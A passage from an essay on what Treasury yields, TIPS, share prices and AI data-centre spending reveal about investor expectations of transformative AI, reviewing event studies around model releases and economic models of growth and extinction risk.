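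They measured how yields changed from 30 trading days (about six weeks) before each release to 30 trading days after it. They also tried a window of 15 trading days on each side. On average, yields fell by more than ten basis points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks after the release. A ten-basis-point fall would raise the price of the ten-year bond described earlier from $610 to about $616.

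Many of the windows overlap, so the main analysis uses a regression instead of a simple average. Suppose a day falls three days after one release and ten days before another. The regression treats that day's change in yields as the sum of two typical effects, one for the third day after a release and one for the tenth day before. Adding up the estimated effects for every day in the window gives the total change around a typical release. This works well only if yields respond to every release in roughly the same way.

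Corporate bond yields also fell, mainly around the releases that lowered Treasury yields. Neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's share price showed a clear pattern. A change of one or two per cent in Nvidia's share price is very hard to detect over several weeks, so the lack of a clear pattern is not very surprising.

### Whether the fall could be luck

Yields move every day for many reasons, so they would show some average change around any 30 dates. Andrews and Farboodi used two tests to judge whether the change around AI releases was unusually large.

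The first, a permutation test, replaces the real release dates with random ones. A computer picks 30 trading days, with the same number in each calendar year as in the real list, and calculates the change in yields around them. It repeats this 5,000 times. If random dates rarely produce a change as large as the real one, chance is a poor explanation for the real change. The test assumes that releases are equally likely on any trading day within a year, which may not be true if one company's release prompts a rival to hurry.

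The time-shift test avoids that assumption. It keeps the release dates fixed, which preserves their clustering, and shifts the whole history of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. A real link between releases and yields should be strongest when the two series are correctly aligned. This test assumes instead that yields behaved in broadly the same way throughout the period. It also requires 199 trading days of data after the last release it includes, so it leaves out the eight dates after July 7, 2025.

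Both tests give a p-value, which is the chance of seeing a change at least this large if releases and yields were unrelated. Economists usually want it below 0.05. Andrews and Farboodi looked at twelve ordinary Treasuries and TIPS of different maturities, and with that many bonds, one might look unusual by luck. They corrected the p-values for this by comparing the largest movement in any of the bonds with the largest movement that random dates or shifted yields produced.

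With the 15-day window, the corrected p-value is 0.039 for the permutation test and 0.080 for the time-shift test. With the 30-day window, the values are 0.132 and 0.150. Only one of the four results passes the usual 0.05 threshold, and it comes from the shorter window, while Andrews and Farboodi prefer the longer one. They note that doubling the smaller p-value for each test gives a single value covering both windows, which is 0.078 for the permutation test and 0.160 for the time-shift test.

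This evidence is suggestive, and it mostly holds up under small changes to the analysis. Andrews and Farboodi dropped every set of one, two or three releases, added controls for economic surprises, market volatility and the mood of the news, and drew their random dates from days with other important events, such as Federal Reserve meetings and inflation reports. In these checks, yields still fell around the releases that seemed to be good news about AI progress, which they examined separately, though the fall became statistically insignificant when they dropped some pairs or trios of dates.

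### Crowded windows and an early start

Sixteen of the 30 release dates are in 2025. Five of those fall between January 30 and February 27, so they behave more like one episode than five. Each window covers the release day and the 15 trading days on either side. Without overlap, the 2025 windows would take up 496 trading days, but a year has only about 250. That leaves very few days with no release nearby to use for comparison.

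Other news fell inside the windows. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed four days before OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-4 and the first Claude in March 2023. The windows for Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1 both include April 2, 2025, when President Trump announced large tariffs. Dropping a few dates at a time is a reasonable check for this problem, but it can't remove all the unrelated news from such a short list.

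Even the release dates are partly a matter of judgement. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, repeated the analysis with a longer list of models. Björkegren dates xAI's Grok 1.5 to March 28, 2024, while Andrews and Farboodi use May 15, 2024. For Google's Gemini 2.0, Björkegren uses December 11, 2024, and Andrews and Farboodi use January 30, 2025. Each pair of dates is about seven weeks apart, so the 15-day windows around them don't overlap.

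Yields start to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the release, which is harder to explain. In Björkegren's estimates for models that the public can't download, the thirty-year yield had fallen by 12.2 basis points by the day before the release and by 17.6 points fifteen days after the release. About 70% of the fall therefore came before most people could use the model.

Andrews and Farboodi point out that some outsiders get early access. METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, received a version of GPT-4.5 seven days before its release. Rumours also spread. Björkegren notes that the odds of a GPT-5 launch on one prediction market began to rise four days before it happened, and that information about how good the model would be had been emerging gradually for months. Early access and rumours can explain a lead of several days. A lead of two or three weeks is harder to explain,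 because people who knew about the model would also have had to trade Treasuries or talk to somebody who did.

PIMCO avoided this problem by counting only the release days. It tracked a forward rate, the interest rate that today's bond prices imply for a five-year loan starting five years from now. On 43 days when OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI or DeepSeek released a significant model, the real forward rate fell by about 100 basis points in total, even though it rose by about 100 over the whole period since January 2023.

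The fall averaged 2.3 basis points per release day. PIMCO did not report how often 43 random days would show as large a fall. If yields typically move by six basis points in a day, about one in a hundred random sets of 43 days would show a total change of 100 basis points or more in either direction. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, provided that PIMCO chose the dates without looking at how yields had moved.

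### Releases that brought forecasts forward

A new model can impress or disappoint people. To separate the two cases, Andrews and Farboodi used a Metaculus question about when the first general AI will arrive. The question requires a single system to pass a demanding version of the Turing test, show general robotic abilities and do well on a set of knowledge tests. They compared the median forecast 15 trading days before each release with the median 15 trading days after it. The forecast date moved earlier for 17 releases and later for the other 13.

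These are the corrected p-values for each group:

| Change in the forecast | Random dates, 15 days | Shifted yields, 15 days | Random dates, 30 days | Shifted yields, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date moved closer (17 releases) | 0.007 | 0.030 | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| Date moved further away (13 releases) | 0.976 | 1.000 | 0.744 | 1.000 |

Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases that seemed to be good news about AI progress. The evidence is much stronger for this group than for all 30 releases together, and three of its four p-values are below 0.05. The changes around the other 13 are no larger than chance would produce. When Andrews and Farboodi split the period by calendar year, they found that yields fell around the good-news releases in each part, while the results for disappointing releases varied a lot.

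The second group is smaller and its estimates are noisy, so a clear result in only the first group doesn't prove that the groups differ. A better test is to rank all 30 releases by how far the forecast moved and again by how far yields moved, then compare the rankings. With the 15-day window, the correlation between the rankings is 0.61 for ten-year TIPS and 0.50 for ten-year Treasuries, where 1 would be a perfect match. The releases that moved the forecast date for general AI forward the most tended to coincide with the largest falls in yields. The corrected p-value is 0.003, but with the 30-day window the correlations shrink to about 0.2 and the p-value rises to 0.441.

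Yields didn't rise around disappointing releases, as they should have if good news about AI lowers them. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases weren't bad news. Metaculus also has a forecast of the probability that AI will match human intelligence before 2040. That probability still rose by 0.5 percentage points on average around the 13 releases that pushed the first forecast back, compared with 1.3 points around the other 17.

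This explanation is plausible but rests on very little data. By autumn 2023 forecasters put the probability above 95%, which left almost no room for it to rise. Nearly all of the difference between the groups therefore comes from the seven release dates in 2022 and 2023.

### Testing for a change in the odds of extinction

Yields would fall if investors came to think extinction less likely, perhaps because each new model had arrived without disaster and seemed easy enough to control. They would also fall if investors lost hope of a world of unlimited plenty. Andrews and Farboodi tested whether such changes could explain the whole fall in yields. Their test relied on the fact that the chance of extinction cancels out when one compares two payments due on the same date.

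They divided the price of an ordinary Treasury by the price of a TIPS with the same maturity. With the ten-year bonds described earlier, the ratio is $610 to $751, or 0.812. If investors decided that extinction was slightly less likely, both prices might rise by 1%, to $616 and $759, and the ratio would stay at 0.812. If they instead expected inflation to be 0.1 percentage points lower each year, only the ordinary bond's price would rise, and the ratio would increase to 0.820.

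Across all 30 releases, the ratio hardly changed for short bonds but rose for long ones. The rise becomes marginally significant at a maturity of nine years and clearer at longer maturities. Changing odds of extinction or unlimited plenty therefore can't fully explain the change in bond prices. The rise suggests that investors also came to expect lower long-run inflation.

The test can't show how much of the fall in yields had other causes. Expected inflation and the perceived risk of extinction could have fallen together. Lower expected inflation would then have moved the ratio, while lower perceived risk would have reduced the yield on TIPS. The ratio could also rise if TIPS became harder to sell, even if expected inflation didn't change.

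The test is even weaker for the 17 good-news releases, which matter most. TIPS yields fell sharply around these releases, but the gap between ordinary and TIPS yields narrowed significantly only at the longest maturities. At short maturities it widened slightly, by an amount that could easily be due to chance. The evidence of lower expected inflation was clearer around the disappointing releases, when yields barely moved. So for most maturities, the ratio doesn't rule out that impressive new models made investors less worried about extinction.

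### What the fall would mean in a simple model

Andrews and Farboodi also calculated how much beliefs would have to change to explain the fall in yields. They used a version of the Ramsey rule with σ at 0.5, so each point of expected growth adds two points to the real rate and each point of yearly extinction risk adds one. They combined the chances of extinction and unlimited plenty into a single yearly probability.

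They applied the rule to forward rates for loans that start in ten years, by which time they assume AI's effect on growth will have settled. If a ten-year bond yields 2% and a twenty-year bond yields 2.5%, for example, lending from year ten to year twenty earns about 3% a year. Greater uncertainty about growth would lower these forward rates more for longer loans. The rates fell by about the same amount for every loan length, so uncertainty seems to explain little of the fall.

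That leaves a fall of 0.098 percentage points per release. It could mean that investors lowered their forecast of yearly consumption growth by 0.049 points, their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points, or both by smaller amounts. Over 30 releases, the total would be 1.47 points of growth, 2.93 points of risk, or a mixture of the two.

These totals are hard to believe under either interpretation. If growth expectations changed, investors who had expected growth of 1.8% a year when ChatGPT appeared would now expect only 0.3%, despite heavy corporate spending on AI. If instead the yearly chance of an extreme outcome fell by 2.93 points, it must have started at least that high, or about 26% per decade. Even if the danger began only ten years ahead, it would have added about two points to the thirty-year real rate. That rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, so the combined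 contribution of growth and impatience would have had to be negative.

Part of the problem is that multiplying by 30 counts many of the same daily changes two or three times. Thirty windows of 60 daily changes contain 1,800 changes, but the whole period had only about 800 trading days. This calculation uses simple averages, not the regression that allows for overlap. The figures for a single release avoid this double counting, although they may still include the effects of neighbouring releases.

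Andrews and Farboodi themselves doubt the model's assumptions that people can insure against every risk, including losing a job to AI, and that faster growth is unrelated to the chance of an extreme outcome. More powerful AI would probably affect both growth and that chance. They therefore consider models in which yields fall even though investors expect faster growth. These include Maresca's, in which workers fear automation, and Caballero's, in which the gains go to people who save. They say their data can't show which explanation is right.

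### Models that anyone can download

All four developers in the main study keep their best models closed, so customers can use them only through the developer's service. Other developers, such as Meta and DeepSeek, have published their main models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can download these open-weight models, change them and run them on their own computers.

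Björkegren compared 23 open releases with 24 closed ones between late 2022 and August 2025. This table shows the estimated change in Treasury yields from 15 trading days before a release to 15 trading days after it, in basis points:

| Maturity | Open releases | Closed releases | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | −4.5 | −9.8 | 5.3 |
| 5 years | +11.6 | −19.8 | 31.4 |
| 10 years | +12.8 | −19.5 | 32.3 |
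| 30 years | +12.8 | −17.6 | 30.4 |

Long-term yields fell around releases of closed models and rose around releases of open ones. When Björkegren pooled the two, the overall change was roughly zero. So the claim that yields fall when AI advances depends on leaving out about half of the well-known models.

The difference between open and closed releases is highly significant for long bonds. The rise around open releases is less certain, with p-values of 0.07 for the ten-year bond and 0.06 for the thirty-year bond, and in some checks Björkegren couldn't distinguish it from the general upward trend in yields. The closed releases are mostly the same ones that Andrews and Farboodi used, so they don't independently confirm the fall in yields around closed releases.

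Open models also tend to be less capable than closed ones, and many come from China. Björkegren split the releases by Arena score, by distance from the best model at the time and, among open models, by whether the developer was Chinese. None of these explained the pattern as well as openness did. Splitting the releases by whether Metaculus forecasts moved closer or further away made no meaningful difference either, even though Andrews and Farboodi got a strong result from the same forecasts. Opposite responses to open and closed models might have cancelled out, but the estimates that split releases by both openness and forecast direction are too imprecise to show this.

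One possible explanation is that open models lead more companies to invest. Large technology firms can pay for their own AI projects, but smaller firms adapting an open model may have to borrow for computers and staff, and that borrowing would push rates up. Investors might also expect the gains from open models to spread more widely, which would fit the economic models in which yields fall because AI enriches only a few people.

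A third possibility is that investors consider open models more likely to lead to catastrophe. Some AI researchers do, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. But a change in the odds of extinction would move the yields on ordinary Treasuries and TIPS of the same maturity equally. For thirty-year bonds, Björkegren found that the gap between open and closed releases was 27 to 30 basis points in ordinary yields but only 15 to 18 in TIPS yields. Fear of extinction could therefore explain at most the TIPS gap, and something else, probably expected inflation, must explain the rest of the gap in ordinary yields.

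### Whether AI makes US debt safer

Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that a Treasury bond's promise of repayment becomes more valuable when growth prospects improve. The government repays its debt out of future primary surpluses (taxes minus all spending except interest), and faster growth raises tax revenue by much more than it raises spending. Anyone who owns a Treasury bond is therefore betting on growth and so, they say, on AI. All the explanations so far instead treat the bond as a safe promise whose value depends only on how much people want money in the future.

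Their evidence comes from the Congressional Budget Office's rules of thumb for how growth affects the budget. If productivity grows 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly for a decade, revenue falls by $572 billion and mandatory spending by only $43 billion. Revenue responds more to growth because higher incomes push people into higher tax brackets, while pensions already being paid rise only with inflation and the cost of Medicare depends mostly on how many people turn 65.

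Kung, Lustig and Paron calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US government debt, which is worth about $32 trillion. They say ordinary Treasury yields would fall by about 70 basis points if markets fully reflected this gain. With an extra 0.5 percentage points of growth, debt would reach about 124% of GDP in 2055 instead of 172%.

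The calculation already accounts for growth raising real interest rates, which reduces the gain by about half. So Kung, Lustig and Paron don't reject the Ramsey rule. They think safer debt more than offsets its effect for the US government.

The essay's numbers are not entirely consistent. It first gives the fall in yields as 70 basis points, then later as 101. A gain of $1.3 trillion is about 4% of the debt's value, which would correspond to a fall of 101 points if the debt had a duration of four years, or 70 if it had a duration of nearly six. The essay also says revenue grows 7% faster than GDP in one place and 53% faster in another.

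Around the 17 AI model releases studied, the ten-year yield fell by 9.0 basis points over fifteen days. If 0.1 percentage points of extra growth lowers yields by 70 basis points, that fall implies that investors raised their growth forecasts by about 0.013 percentage points per release. Under Andrews and Farboodi's simple model, a similar fall implies that investors cut their forecasts by 0.049 percentage points. The same fall in yields can therefore mean that investors are becoming more hopeful about growth, if their main concern is the government's finances, or less hopeful, if it is their own future consumption.

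Earlier research by two of the three gives reason to doubt that the fiscal effect is this large. Gómez-Cram, Kung and Lustig (*Can Treasury Markets Add and Subtract?*, 2025) studied how yields respond when the Congressional Budget Office publishes the cost of a proposed law. They estimated that a lasting deficit increase of 1% of GDP raises the ten-year yield by 6.75 basis points. According to the essay on AI, an extra 0.1 points of growth changes deficits by $388 billion over ten years, or roughly 0.1% of GDP. By the earlier estimate, that should move yields by less than one basis point, not 70.

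The comparison is rough, since the budget gains from faster growth keep increasing after the first decade and markets may respond weakly to laws that might not pass. Gómez-Cram, Kung and Lustig found effects three times as large for emergency spending, which usually passes. Even if tripled, the AI effect would be two or three basis points, and that is for growth news much bigger than a single model release is likely to bring.

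The government may not keep the extra money either. Kung, Lustig and Paron warn that Congress could respond to surpluses by cutting taxes, as it did in 2001 and 2003. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, a Brookings working paper, lists other ways AI could use up the gains. Longer lives would raise spending on the old, displaced workers would need support, and an AI arms race could increase the defence budget. Income would also shift from wages to capital, which might lower the average tax rate.

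Credit default swaps, which insure against a default, can be used to test the fiscal explanation. If AI made investors more confident that the US government would repay its debt, swaps on that debt should get cheaper. Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in the price of five-year swaps around releases, although five-year Treasury yields did fall. They also found no sign that Treasury yields fell more than corporate bond yields around the good-news releases, as would be expected if only the government's debt had become safer. This second test is less informative, because investors might have thought that AI made companies safer too.

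The evidence from swaps is weaker than it appears, because the government can make every payment on time and still leave bondholders worse off if inflation reduces what the payments buy. Lustig (2026), in *America's Risky Debt*, reports that bad news about deficits raises Treasury yields without systematically affecting swap prices. Yields rise because investors expect more inflation, want a larger term premium (extra yield for locking up their money for a long time), and will no longer accept as low a yield for the safety of Treasuries. Good news about AI could lower yields in the same ways without changing swap prices. Lustig adds that almost all of this sensitivity to deficits dates from after the pandemic, which is also when the AI releases took place.

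PIMCO found some support for this, estimating that a lower term premium accounts for about half of the fall in long-term yields around AI releases. But a lower term premium could equally come from workers who fear for their jobs and want to hold safe assets, so this estimate doesn't favour the fiscal explanation over Maresca's.

TIPS yields are more of a problem. Kung, Lustig and Paron attribute 39 of their 101 basis points to lower expected inflation, so ordinary yields should fall clearly more than TIPS yields. Long bonds roughly fit this pattern, but around the 17 releases that brought forecasts forward, short-term TIPS yields fell at least as much as ordinary short-term yields.

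Better government finances should lower yields around releases of both closed and open-weight models, because a company that becomes more productive pays more tax whichever kind it uses. If the rise that Björkegren found around open releases is real, better government finances can't be the main reason that yields move when a new model comes out.

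## What long-term rates, share prices and AI spending imply in 2026

In January 2023, when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish published their essay, low real interest rates were the main evidence that investors did not expect transformative AI. Rates are no longer low, as the ten-year and thirty-year TIPS yields have both more than doubled since then.

| Maturity | Early 2023 | Before the Iran war | Latest |
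|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.29% (January average) | 1.72% (February 27, 2026) | 2.91% (December 2, 2026) |
| 20 years | 1.73% (average for all of 2023) | 2.33% (2025 average) | 2.92% (September 2026 average) |
| 30 years | 1.42% (January average) | 2.52% (February 2026 average) | about 2.95% (September 24, 2026) |

The averages come from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED series *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity*, the matching series for twenty and thirty years, and the bank's archive, ALFRED. The other ten-year figures are from Convex Trade's *10Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2026* and EconoTimes, and the latest thirty-year figure is from Kotok (2026), in *The Scott Bessent Trade*, an investment newsletter.

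A ten-year real yield of 2.91% is high compared with the past fifteen years, but not with earlier years. The yield averaged 2.69% in June 2007 and 2.89% in November 2008, when hardly any investors were thinking about AI.

If AI explained the whole rise in yields since January 2023, investors would now see a new chance of about 15% that AI will make a ten-year bond's repayment worthless to them. For the thirty-year bond, the figure would be 36%. Both figures come from the formula that converts a chance of worthless repayment into a higher yield. The timing of the rise, however, suggests that AI accounts for much less than all of it.

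Most of the rise in the thirty-year yield came between January and October 2023, when it went from 1.42% to 2.48%. In February 2026 it averaged 2.52%, almost the same as in October 2023. Between those dates, OpenAI went from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 and the largest technology companies more than doubled their yearly investment. If these developments made bond investors expect faster growth or extinction, something else cancelled the effect on the yield.

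### War, monetary policy and government debt

By contrast, about three quarters of the ten-year yield's rise came after February 27, 2026, the last trading day before the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. By late July, according to the economics blog Econbrowser, the ten-year TIPS yield had risen 69 basis points since the start of the war and the thirty-year yield 55. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* shows a similar jump after President Trump's tariff announcement in April 2025.

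The war pushed up oil prices and therefore inflation, but TIPS compensate their owners for inflation, so higher inflation alone shouldn't raise their yields. The war more likely raised them through its effect on Federal Reserve policy. If investors expect the Fed to fight inflation by keeping short-term rates high for several years, they will want a higher real return on a ten-year bond. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) found in late September that the rise in ten-year yields since February was mostly in real rates. *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a comparison of three models by the housing economist Tom Lawler. All three attribute much of the year's increase to expected short-term rates, but they give different results for the term premium.

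Real yields, as measured by TIPS, also rise when expected inflation falls and ordinary Treasury yields don't fall with it. In the summer, Axios' *What the rise in "real yields" says about markets* attributed part of the rise in real yields to fading worries about inflation, as the war seemed to be winding down and Kevin Warsh, the new Federal Reserve chair, sounded tough on inflation.

Monetary policy has much less influence on rates for loans that begin ten years from now. The ten- and thirty-year yields together imply a rate for a twenty-year loan starting in ten years. That rate was about 1.5% in January 2023, 2.9% just before the war and 3.1% in September 2026. So the war and the Federal Reserve can explain most of what happened to ten-year yields in 2026, but something slower had already raised the rate on the later loan by 1.4 percentage points before the war.

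Government debt is the obvious explanation for higher long-term rates. Axios mentions large and growing deficits in the United States and elsewhere, along with a rush by many countries to rearm. But estimates by Gómez-Cram, Kung and Lustig suggest that debt can't explain the whole increase. If a lasting deficit increase of 1% of GDP adds 6.75 basis points to the ten-year yield, a rise of 1.6 percentage points would require a lasting deficit increase of 24% of GDP. Even with the effect three times as large that they found for emergency spending, it would require 8%. However, they measured responses to single laws, and investors may react more strongly once they conclude that no Congress will ever close the deficit.

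None of these causes rules out a role for AI. Even if a model attributes higher yields to expected short-term rates, investors may expect those rates because AI has raised the natural rate of interest.

### Borrowing for data centres

AI can also raise interest rates even if nobody expects explosive growth. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, collected the capital spending of the five companies that build most AI data centres: Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Their combined spending rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025, and is forecast to reach $755 billion in 2026. That would be an increase from 0.6% to 2.4% of US GDP over the four years. Spending in the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s peaked at about 1.5%.

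A company that expects to earn 15% a year on a data centre will borrow at 6%. This extra borrowing raises interest rates until other borrowers give up their projects or savers put more aside. Wachter and Wachter assume that AI hardware lasts four years. On that assumption, a borrower only needs to be confident about demand for computing over the next four years, so its willingness to borrow reveals very little about the growth it expects in 2045.

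AI investment has become a standard explanation for high yields. The Reuters columnist Mike Dolan cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of $7.6 trillion in AI capital spending over five years, and reports that Barclays and the Institute of International Finance expect AI investment to raise the natural rate. Dolan thinks this helps explain why shares and bond yields rose together in 2026 despite an oil shock.

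The size of the effect is less clear. If extra private investment moves yields as much as an equal government deficit, the additional 1.8% of GDP would add only about 12 basis points to the ten-year yield, or 36 with the larger estimate. The comparison is loose because these companies build all over the world and pay for much of it from profits, although profits spent on data centres cannot be lent to anyone else. Still, the thirty-year yield barely changed between late 2023 and early 2026 while the spending more than doubled, which also suggests a modest effect.

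Dolan describes a force that could instead lower rates. Dario Perkins, an economist at TS Lombard, found that estimates of the natural rate have moved closely with wages' share of GDP, which is falling. Perkins concludes that either the wage share will recover or the talk of permanently higher yields "is probably wrong". Barclays' economists expect AI combined with humanoid robots to shift even more income from workers to owners of capital. That would fit Caballero's model, in which owners save most of their gains and rates end up lower.

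### What yields would be if investors agreed with the forecasters

*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project (2026), gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. This is a forecast of ability, but interest rates depend on how that ability affects consumption and survival. The table covers several possibilities, assuming that the change begins at the start of 2028, growth is otherwise 1.8%, and σ is 1. Each range runs from the result at a 35% chance to the result at a 65% chance.

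| What follows if the forecast comes true | Rise in the 10-year real yield | Rise in the 30-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 5% a year | 0.9–1.7 points | 0.8–1.6 points |
| Growth of 10% a year | 1.9–4.0 points | 1.3–2.9 points |
| Growth of 30% a year | 3.7–8.6 points | 1.4–3.5 points |
| Human extinction | 4.3–10.5 points | 1.4–3.5 points |
| **Actual rise since January 2023** | **1.6 points** | **1.5 points** |

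The ten-year yield is a better test than the thirty-year yield of whether investors agree with the forecasters. If investors saw even a 35% chance of explosive growth or extinction beginning in 2028, the ten-year yield should have risen by about four percentage points. It rose by 1.6, and war and monetary policy probably account for most of that. The thirty-year yield's rise falls within every range, which alone would suggest that investors might already agree with the forecasters.

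Only the row with 5% growth fits both yields, and only if AI has caused nearly all of the rise. So bond investors either give such AI much lower odds, or expect it to change the economy slowly even after it outperforms every expert. The second view is defensible because building factories and getting permits takes years. Someone could accept the whole forecast about AI's abilities and still expect 3% growth in 2030.

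This conclusion depends on the Ramsey rule. In Maresca's model of workers who fear automation, or in Caballero's model, yields could stay low even if investors fully agreed with the forecasters. The row for extinction is more robust, because those models don't remove the effect of extinction risk.

Yields showed no lasting change after the update appeared on November 10, though few bond traders are likely to have read the forecast. Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026) reports that the ordinary thirty-year yield fell by 0.185 percentage points in the six trading days to November 23, to its lowest since November 9.

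### When hope and fear offset each other

The long-term rate could look ordinary even if investors saw large chances of both explosive growth and stagnation, because the two can offset each other. Suppose investors see a 20% chance of 30% annual growth starting now, a 28% chance that growth stops, and a 52% chance of ordinary growth. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, the thirty-year real rate is 2.8%, the same as if ordinary growth were certain.

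An extra unit of consumption is worth 1.7 times as much after thirty years without growth as after thirty years of ordinary growth. Fear of stagnation therefore raises the bond's price enough to offset the effect of a possible boom.

The two expectations wouldn't cancel out at every maturity. In this example the ten-year rate is about 4.2%, because explosive growth makes people rich within a few years, while stagnation takes decades to leave them much poorer than they would otherwise have been. Short rates would then be well above long ones. In September 2026, real yields averaged 2.64% at ten years and 2.92% at twenty, and the thirty-year yield was about 2.95%. Yields rose with maturity, which is evidence against the idea that investors expect a boom but fear of stagnation offsets its effect on rates.

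Fear of a collapse could hide expectations of a boom. A 13% chance that consumption halves within ten years would be enough to cancel the effect of a 20% chance of a boom on the ten-year rate. An investor who expects AI to make a few people rich and many people much poorer might hold roughly those beliefs. Option prices could in principle reveal them, since options are worth more when the possible outcomes are further apart, but most options expire in far less than ten years.

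### What a high share price can mean

The simplest formula for the value of a share assumes that dividends grow at a constant rate g forever and that investors discount them at a constant rate r. With a yearly extinction risk of h, it becomes:

dividend ÷ price = r + h − g

In May 2026 the companies in the S&P 500 index paid dividends worth 1.06% of their share prices, which Wachter and Wachter describe as a price of about 94 times dividends. The formula therefore puts r + h − g at about 1%. The market would have the same valuation if investors expected 7% growth and wanted an 8% return, or expected 3% growth and wanted a 4% return. It would also be the same if they expected 8% growth, wanted an 8% return, and saw a 1% risk of extinction every year. A boom that raised growth and discount rates equally would not change the valuation.

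The index also leaves out private companies such as OpenAI. Some of the eventual profits may go to companies that don't exist yet, so the economy could boom while today's shareholders do badly.

Wachter and Wachter's estimate of 7% long-run growth depends heavily on assumptions about how investors price shares. They add a 5% equity premium to the thirty-year TIPS yield of 2.7%, round the sum to 8%, and subtract the dividend yield. Nobody can observe the premium, and each percentage point of it changes the growth estimate by a point. Their own model produces a premium of about 3.5% on a claim to all consumption. Using that figure for shares would give growth of 5.1%, though the premium on shares should be higher because they are riskier than consumption as a whole. Share buybacks also raise dividends per share without any growth in the companies themselves.

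### AI shares as insurance

A high price for AI shares might reflect fear of AI. In Chen's model, investors buy these shares as partial insurance against a leap in AI that would leave them a quarter poorer. The leap raises total dividends by half and increases AI shares' portion of them from 15% to 32%, so each dollar of AI dividends becomes $3.20, while a dollar of dividends from other companies becomes only $1.20. Because the investors are poorer after the leap, they also value each dollar about three times as much as before.

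The chance of a leap doesn't have to be large for this to matter.

| Yearly chance of a leap | Share of leaps that are fatal | Price ÷ dividends, AI shares | Price ÷ dividends, other shares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 0.8% | 0% | 21.2 | 12.3 | 1.7 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

A 1% chance of a leap that has a one-in-five chance of killing everyone gives the same ratio, 1.7, as a 0.8% chance of a leap that kills nobody, so the relative price again can't show how dangerous a leap would be.

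Expected taxes also affect the price of AI shares. If investors believed that the government would redistribute the gains from a leap in AI, they would need less insurance against it and would pay less for AI shares. Without such transfers, AI shares have no finite price in the model if the leap is extreme enough. In Chen's example, output rises tenfold, but the typical investor's consumption still halves.

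The evidence for the model is thin. Chen points out that the NASDAQ, which has many technology companies, has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015. Faster profit growth could explain that without any demand for insurance, and the paper acknowledges that both indexes are poor stand-ins for its two kinds of share. The model also produces price-dividend ratios between 10 and 27, while the actual ratio for the S&P 500 is 94. Returns would be a better test. People accept a lower average return on insurance, so if AI shares serve as insurance, they should earn less than other shares over the long run unless a leap occurs. So far they have earned much more, but a few years in which investors were still bidding up the price are not enough to show whether the model is right.

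### What the spending implies

The people who decide on AI capital spending know the technology well and are staking hundreds of billions of dollars on it. Wachter and Wachter ask how productive AI would have to be to justify that spending.

A company should keep adding data centres until the last one only just pays for itself. In one model of this decision, investors want a 15% return and hardware loses a quarter of its value each year, so the last $100 of equipment must bring in $40 a year. If AI becomes twice as productive in this model, a company needs twice as much equipment before it reaches that point. Growth in the equipment companies want therefore shows how much more productive they think AI has become.

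If the $155 billion spent in 2022 only replaced worn-out equipment, the five companies owned about $620 billion of equipment that year. They are due to spend $2,452 billion over 2024 to 2027, enough to replace old equipment and multiply the stock by about 2.7. So productivity in the AI sector must also have risen by a factor of about 2.7. The required return cancels out of this calculation, which makes it less fragile than the one based on share prices.

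About 44% of the $2,452 billion is Wachter and Wachter's own estimate for 2027, for which none of the companies has published a formal forecast. Applying the same method to only 2024 through 2026 gives a multiple of about 2.0.

The effect on the whole economy is smaller because the AI sector began at about 3% of output. A single 2.7-fold jump in the sector adds about 5% to GDP by 2030. To get a larger effect, Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of another such jump in each of two years. They chose 50% to represent maximum uncertainty and did not infer it from AI spending.

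| Further jumps by 2030 | Chance | Total extra GDP by 2030 | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

So the spending supports only the first row, which amounts to about 0.8% of extra growth a year. That is far below 30%, but still far above the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years.

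Even the 5% figure depends on the companies being right. Wachter and Wachter mention the fibre-optic cables that firms laid in the late 1990s for customers who never came. They also consider a race in which each company builds as if it will win most of the market. To test this, they repeated the calculation for each company as though it were the only one that mattered, and the multiples ranged from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. Every company is therefore behaving as if its own AI business will at least double in productivity, though this doesn't show that all five can be right at once. Wachter and Wachter add that timid managers might equally well be investing too little.

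Their most useful result for interpreting bond yields is that rare jumps in growth can raise the equity premium much more than the safe real rate. They model a distant future in which AI makes up the entire economy and has a 4% chance of a jump each year. The jumps add nearly four percentage points to expected consumption growth, but if people are moderately risk-averse, the safe real rate rises only from 3.6% to 4.2%, because savers worry about the 24 years in 25 when no jump arrives. The equity premium rises by about three points.

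Faster growth would also make government debt safer, which they estimate could take another 20 to 40 basis points off the increase in Treasury yields. So an investor could expect large gains from AI and still buy Treasuries at nearly the usual yield. But steady growth of 30% a year would push yields far higher, so this applies only to investors who expect occasional large leaps in growth, rather than an explosion that starts soon and continues.

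### The alarm of September 2026

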